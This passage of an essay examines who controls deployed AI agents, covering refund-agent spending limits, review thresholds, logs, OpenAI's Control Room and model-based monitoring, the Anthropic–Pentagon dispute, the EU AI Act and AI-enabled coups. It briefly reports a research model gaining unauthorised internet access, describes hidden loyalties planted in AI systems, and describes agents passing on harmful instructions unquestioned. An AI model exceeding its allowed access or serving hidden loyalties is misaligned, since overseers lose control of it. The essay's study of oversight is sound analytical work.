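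A persistent customer might persuade an AI agent to ignore an instruction forbidding refunds above $200, but a $200 limit in the payment system would still block a $300 refund. Whoever sets that limit therefore has more control over the agent than whoever writes its instructions.

How high the limit should be depends on how soon somebody would notice a fault. If the company can tolerate a loss of L, and a fault would take T working hours to come to light, the agent should be able to pay out no more than

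L / T

an hour, in case every payment is wrong. Let L be $10,000. If the finance department audits refunds once a week, T is 40 hours and the limit is $250 an hour, which covers about four refunds. Customers ask for fifty refunds an hour, worth $3,000. If software checks the payments every hour, the limit can rise to $10,000 and the agent can handle all of them. Cheaper verification therefore lets the company delegate more to the agent and to the department that runs it.

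In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) add that an agent needs tighter control when nobody can undo its actions, and less trust when others can easily verify its work. The company can cancel store credit but would struggle to recover cash from a stranger's bank account, so it could give the agent a high limit for credit and a low one for cash.

### Thresholds and logs

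Whoever sets the dollar threshold above which an AI agent must refer refund requests to a human reviewer decides how much real authority she has, perhaps without noticing. Suppose the agent receives 2,000 requests a week, of which 15% are for more than $100 and 4% are for more than $200. If it refers everything above $100, the reviewer gets 300 cases a week. At 12 minutes each, she can review 200 in 40 hours, and she will rubber-stamp the rest. If the threshold is $200, she gets 80 cases and can decide every one herself, but the agent settles 220 more requests on its own.

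MIT CISR advises companies to sort decisions by how clearly the data determine the answer and how much a mistake would cost. An AI agent can pay a $30 refund for a part that never arrived, because the answer is clear and a mistake would cost little. The answer is also clear when quoting a price to a customer, but mistakes are costly. One NZ's leaders ruled that the company must never get a customer's price wrong, and the company uses that rule to decide which conversations need a person. A person should lead on a claim that a faulty part ruined a $100,000 machine, because the answer is unclear and a mistake would be expensive.

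A customer might mention the ruined machine in passing while asking for $30 back, and a threshold based on the amount would miss it. Software that reads every message can catch such cases, so the company can base referrals on content as well as amount. The head of customer service then loses some control over referrals to whoever tells the software what to look for.

The central technology team usually keeps the logs because it runs the systems that produce them. If the head of customer service sees only the team's monthly summary, she depends on the team for information, much as the head of sales depends on regional managers. Cheap monitoring lets her run her own software over the logs if the team gives her access.

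The cost of monitoring is unlikely to be an obstacle. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) says that monitoring the company's models takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. At that rate, monitoring a refund agent that costs $200 a week to run would cost another $40, or about an hour and a half of a clerk's time at $25 an hour.

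### The right to stop the system

The head of customer service can switch the refund agent off, the technology team can cut its access to payments, and the vendor can end the service. A company can safely give many people the right to stop an agent, because a mistaken stop usually only causes a delay.

OpenAI has centralized this right in its own research. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company contains models during research, monitors them when its staff use them, and guards against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system that tracks every research job running a model. Once someone decides to stop or pause a job, the system halts the model's output within 35 seconds.

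According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI uses other models to check what the model under study writes and does. Depending on the risk, they raise an alert or pause the job themselves, and OpenAI's Control Room system then refuses the job's requests to run the model. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, it refuses all requests until it works again. It covers OpenAI's most advanced research but not customers' services, such as a refund agent built on its models, which OpenAI can take offline by other means.

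A research team at OpenAI therefore no longer has the final say over whether its own job continues. Part of that decision now belongs to a central system, and part to whoever decides what the monitoring models should treat as dangerous. In August OpenAI also said that it would pause an activity if staff could not show within 30 minutes that a warning was false, so an unresolved warning is enough to stop the work. OpenAI had practical reasons to want a faster way to stop work. It paused training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model had gained limited internet access.

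Stopping an AI system when in doubt suits research, where a pause mainly causes delay. It would also suit refunds, because fifty customers an hour can wait. In a hospital, stopping a system might hurt patients, so the hospital needs staff who can take over. Even the packaging company may struggle with a long stop once it has dismissed its thirty clerks. It would still have the right to stop the agent, but it could hardly do so for more than a day.

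### What the vendor controls

By training the model, the vendor shapes what the agent does in cases its instructions don't cover, as Park's experiments showed. Vendors often replace their models. If the refund agent approves 70% of requests with one version and 76% with the next, the company pays 120 more refunds a week, worth $7,200, although nobody there decided to be more generous.

Cheap monitoring gives the company some protection, because the company can run a few hundred old requests through the new version before it switches and compare the answers. It could also download an open model and run it on its own computers, where no vendor can change or withdraw it, but it would then have to maintain the model and its safeguards itself.

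Vendors also set policies that forbid certain uses. A vendor can enforce its policy only as far as it can see what customers do. If the model runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor can check requests automatically, but it does not see what the customer's staff do with the answers. If the model runs on a customer's closed network, the vendor may see nothing.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

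A usage policy dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) became public in February 2026. Anthropic had worked with the military since June 2024 and had put its Claude models on classified government networks. According to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), the company accepted every lawful national security use except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons and that mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights.

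The department wanted full access. TechRadar reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline and threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production. On February 27, after talks failed, he moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI made its own deal with the department.

A week later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that operational decisions belong to the military and that no private company should take part in them. He described the two exceptions as limits on broad areas of use. He also listed the military's uses of Anthropic's models, including intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations.

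On this account, Anthropic has no say over targets. But analysis and planning can determine which targets an officer considers and in what order. If an officer approves a strike from a list generated by software, a human has made the decision, so Anthropic's exception for fully autonomous weapons does not apply. Whether the officer has real authority depends on how much time and independent information he has, which the exceptions do not address.

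The government argued that Anthropic might manipulate future software updates to interfere with military operations. According to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company replied in an April court filing that it had no visibility into Claude and no "kill switch" once the government had deployed it, and that the Pentagon could test models beforehand. The Associated Press reported in Newsday that Anthropic said it could not manipulate Claude on classified networks. S&P Global reported that Anthropic's lawyer had made the same point at an earlier hearing and that the government's lawyer had not disputed it. Anthropic's head of public sector work testified that the company could not install an update without the Pentagon's knowledge and action.

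If so, the Pentagon held nearly every control listed in the refund agent's table. It gave the system its instructions and access, could read the logs and stop the system, and decided when to accept a new version. Anthropic had trained the model and could decline to supply the next one, but it could not verify that the Pentagon was respecting the two exceptions. A vendor in that position has to get its limits into the contract or the model's training before deployment. This helps explain why both sides fought so hard over two clauses that, as far as Anthropic knew, had not affected a single mission.

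In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, 2026). In a separate case, an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the designation. On August 27, Lin ruled that the measures were illegal. According to Huamani's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), she found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it and had no clear basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. The Washington case was still pending then, and observers expected the government to contest Lin's ruling.

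The ruling still lets the Pentagon drop Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Switching suppliers is a customer's strongest control over a vendor, and OpenAI's quick deal shows that a vendor's conditions may do little to bind a customer that has other suppliers to choose from. The packaging company can also switch vendors, though it would have to test its instructions again on the new model.

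### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act assigns some of these controls, but mainly for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, from the deployer. A provider must build a high-risk system so that it logs events automatically and a person can understand its limits, reject or reverse its output, and stop it.

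The deployer must follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it has reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

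These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products already subject to EU safety law.

The refund agent is not on the list of high-risk uses. Since August 2026 the law has required that customers be able to tell they are dealing with software, but it does not require a person to oversee the agent. The list does include software that monitors and evaluates employees' performance, so a digest that rates regional managers on their calls would probably count. The packaging company would then have to oversee the digest far more carefully than the refund agent.

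A company can also become a provider without meaning to, by turning a general-purpose model into a tool for ranking job applicants. It then takes on the provider's duties, although it had no say in how the vendor trained the model. The vendor has had to give such companies technical documentation since August 2025. Cheap monitoring helps deployers meet their own duties, because software can watch a system and flag risks. But the Act sets no minimum time per case, so a deployer could appoint a trained reviewer with full authority and still give her 72 seconds to decide. A court might hold that the "necessary support" includes enough time.

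### Staff who can refuse

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove that need. They worry about AI systems loyal to one leader, loyalties that developers hide in a system, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems.

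The argument also applies to unlawful orders in an ordinary organization. Suppose the packaging company's top management wants to refuse refunds that customers are legally entitled to. If thirty clerks must carry out the order, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that all thirty comply is 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or about 21%. If the order instead needs only three people to change the agent's instructions, the chance that all three comply is 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%.

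The agent itself may carry out a harmful instruction without objecting. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organizations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without question. For current AI systems, they argue, this covers any request that does not break a hard rule from the vendor's training or the system's instructions. An instruction to treat parts as non-returnable after seven days breaks no such rule, even if the law gives customers thirty. When agents pass tasks to other agents, they also pass on the harmful instruction without questioning it.

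Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralized economic power can lead to centralized political power. They also expect people to have less reason to invest in their own skills. That would further weaken employee refusal as a safeguard, since an employee who is easy to replace risks more by refusing.

But people refuse less often than the argument assumes. Robodebt, for example, ran for years with its staff's cooperation. Refusals also aren't independent. If an order looks lawful, all thirty clerks may carry it out, and if one refuses, her manager can give the work to another clerk. The 21% figure is therefore too low for most orders. The safeguard matters most for orders that are plainly wrong and need many people at once, as in Moscow.

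AI systems can also refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar themselves want developers to train systems not to assist illegal seizures of power. Such a system would refuse every time, whereas a clerk might give in to keep her job. Park's tests suggest that a vendor's training can make a model hold to such a choice under pressure. But the vendor decides what the system refuses, and a customer who dislikes the refusals can look for a more compliant model. A clerk who refuses can also warn a journalist or a court, which an AI refund agent normally cannot do.

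An order to an AI agent can be easier to prove than an order to a person. A manager can hint to thirty clerks that they should be stricter and leave no record, but someone has to write down the agent's new rule. If the logs keep old versions of the instructions, an investigator can find the exact sentence, its date and the account that entered it. This helps only if the people who gave the order cannot delete the logs and someone outside their control can read them.

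Refusal can also do harm. An official who ignores a new law because she dislikes the elected minister weakens democratic control, and software that applies the law as written would strengthen it. The hard part is keeping people who will refuse unlawful orders without letting each of them veto lawful policy.

Laws that require human oversight ensure that some people can still refuse. A company can do something similar at little cost by sending every change in an agent's instructions to an auditor who reports to the board. The auditor does not answer to the executive who wants the change, even if all three people who can rewrite the refund agent's rules do.
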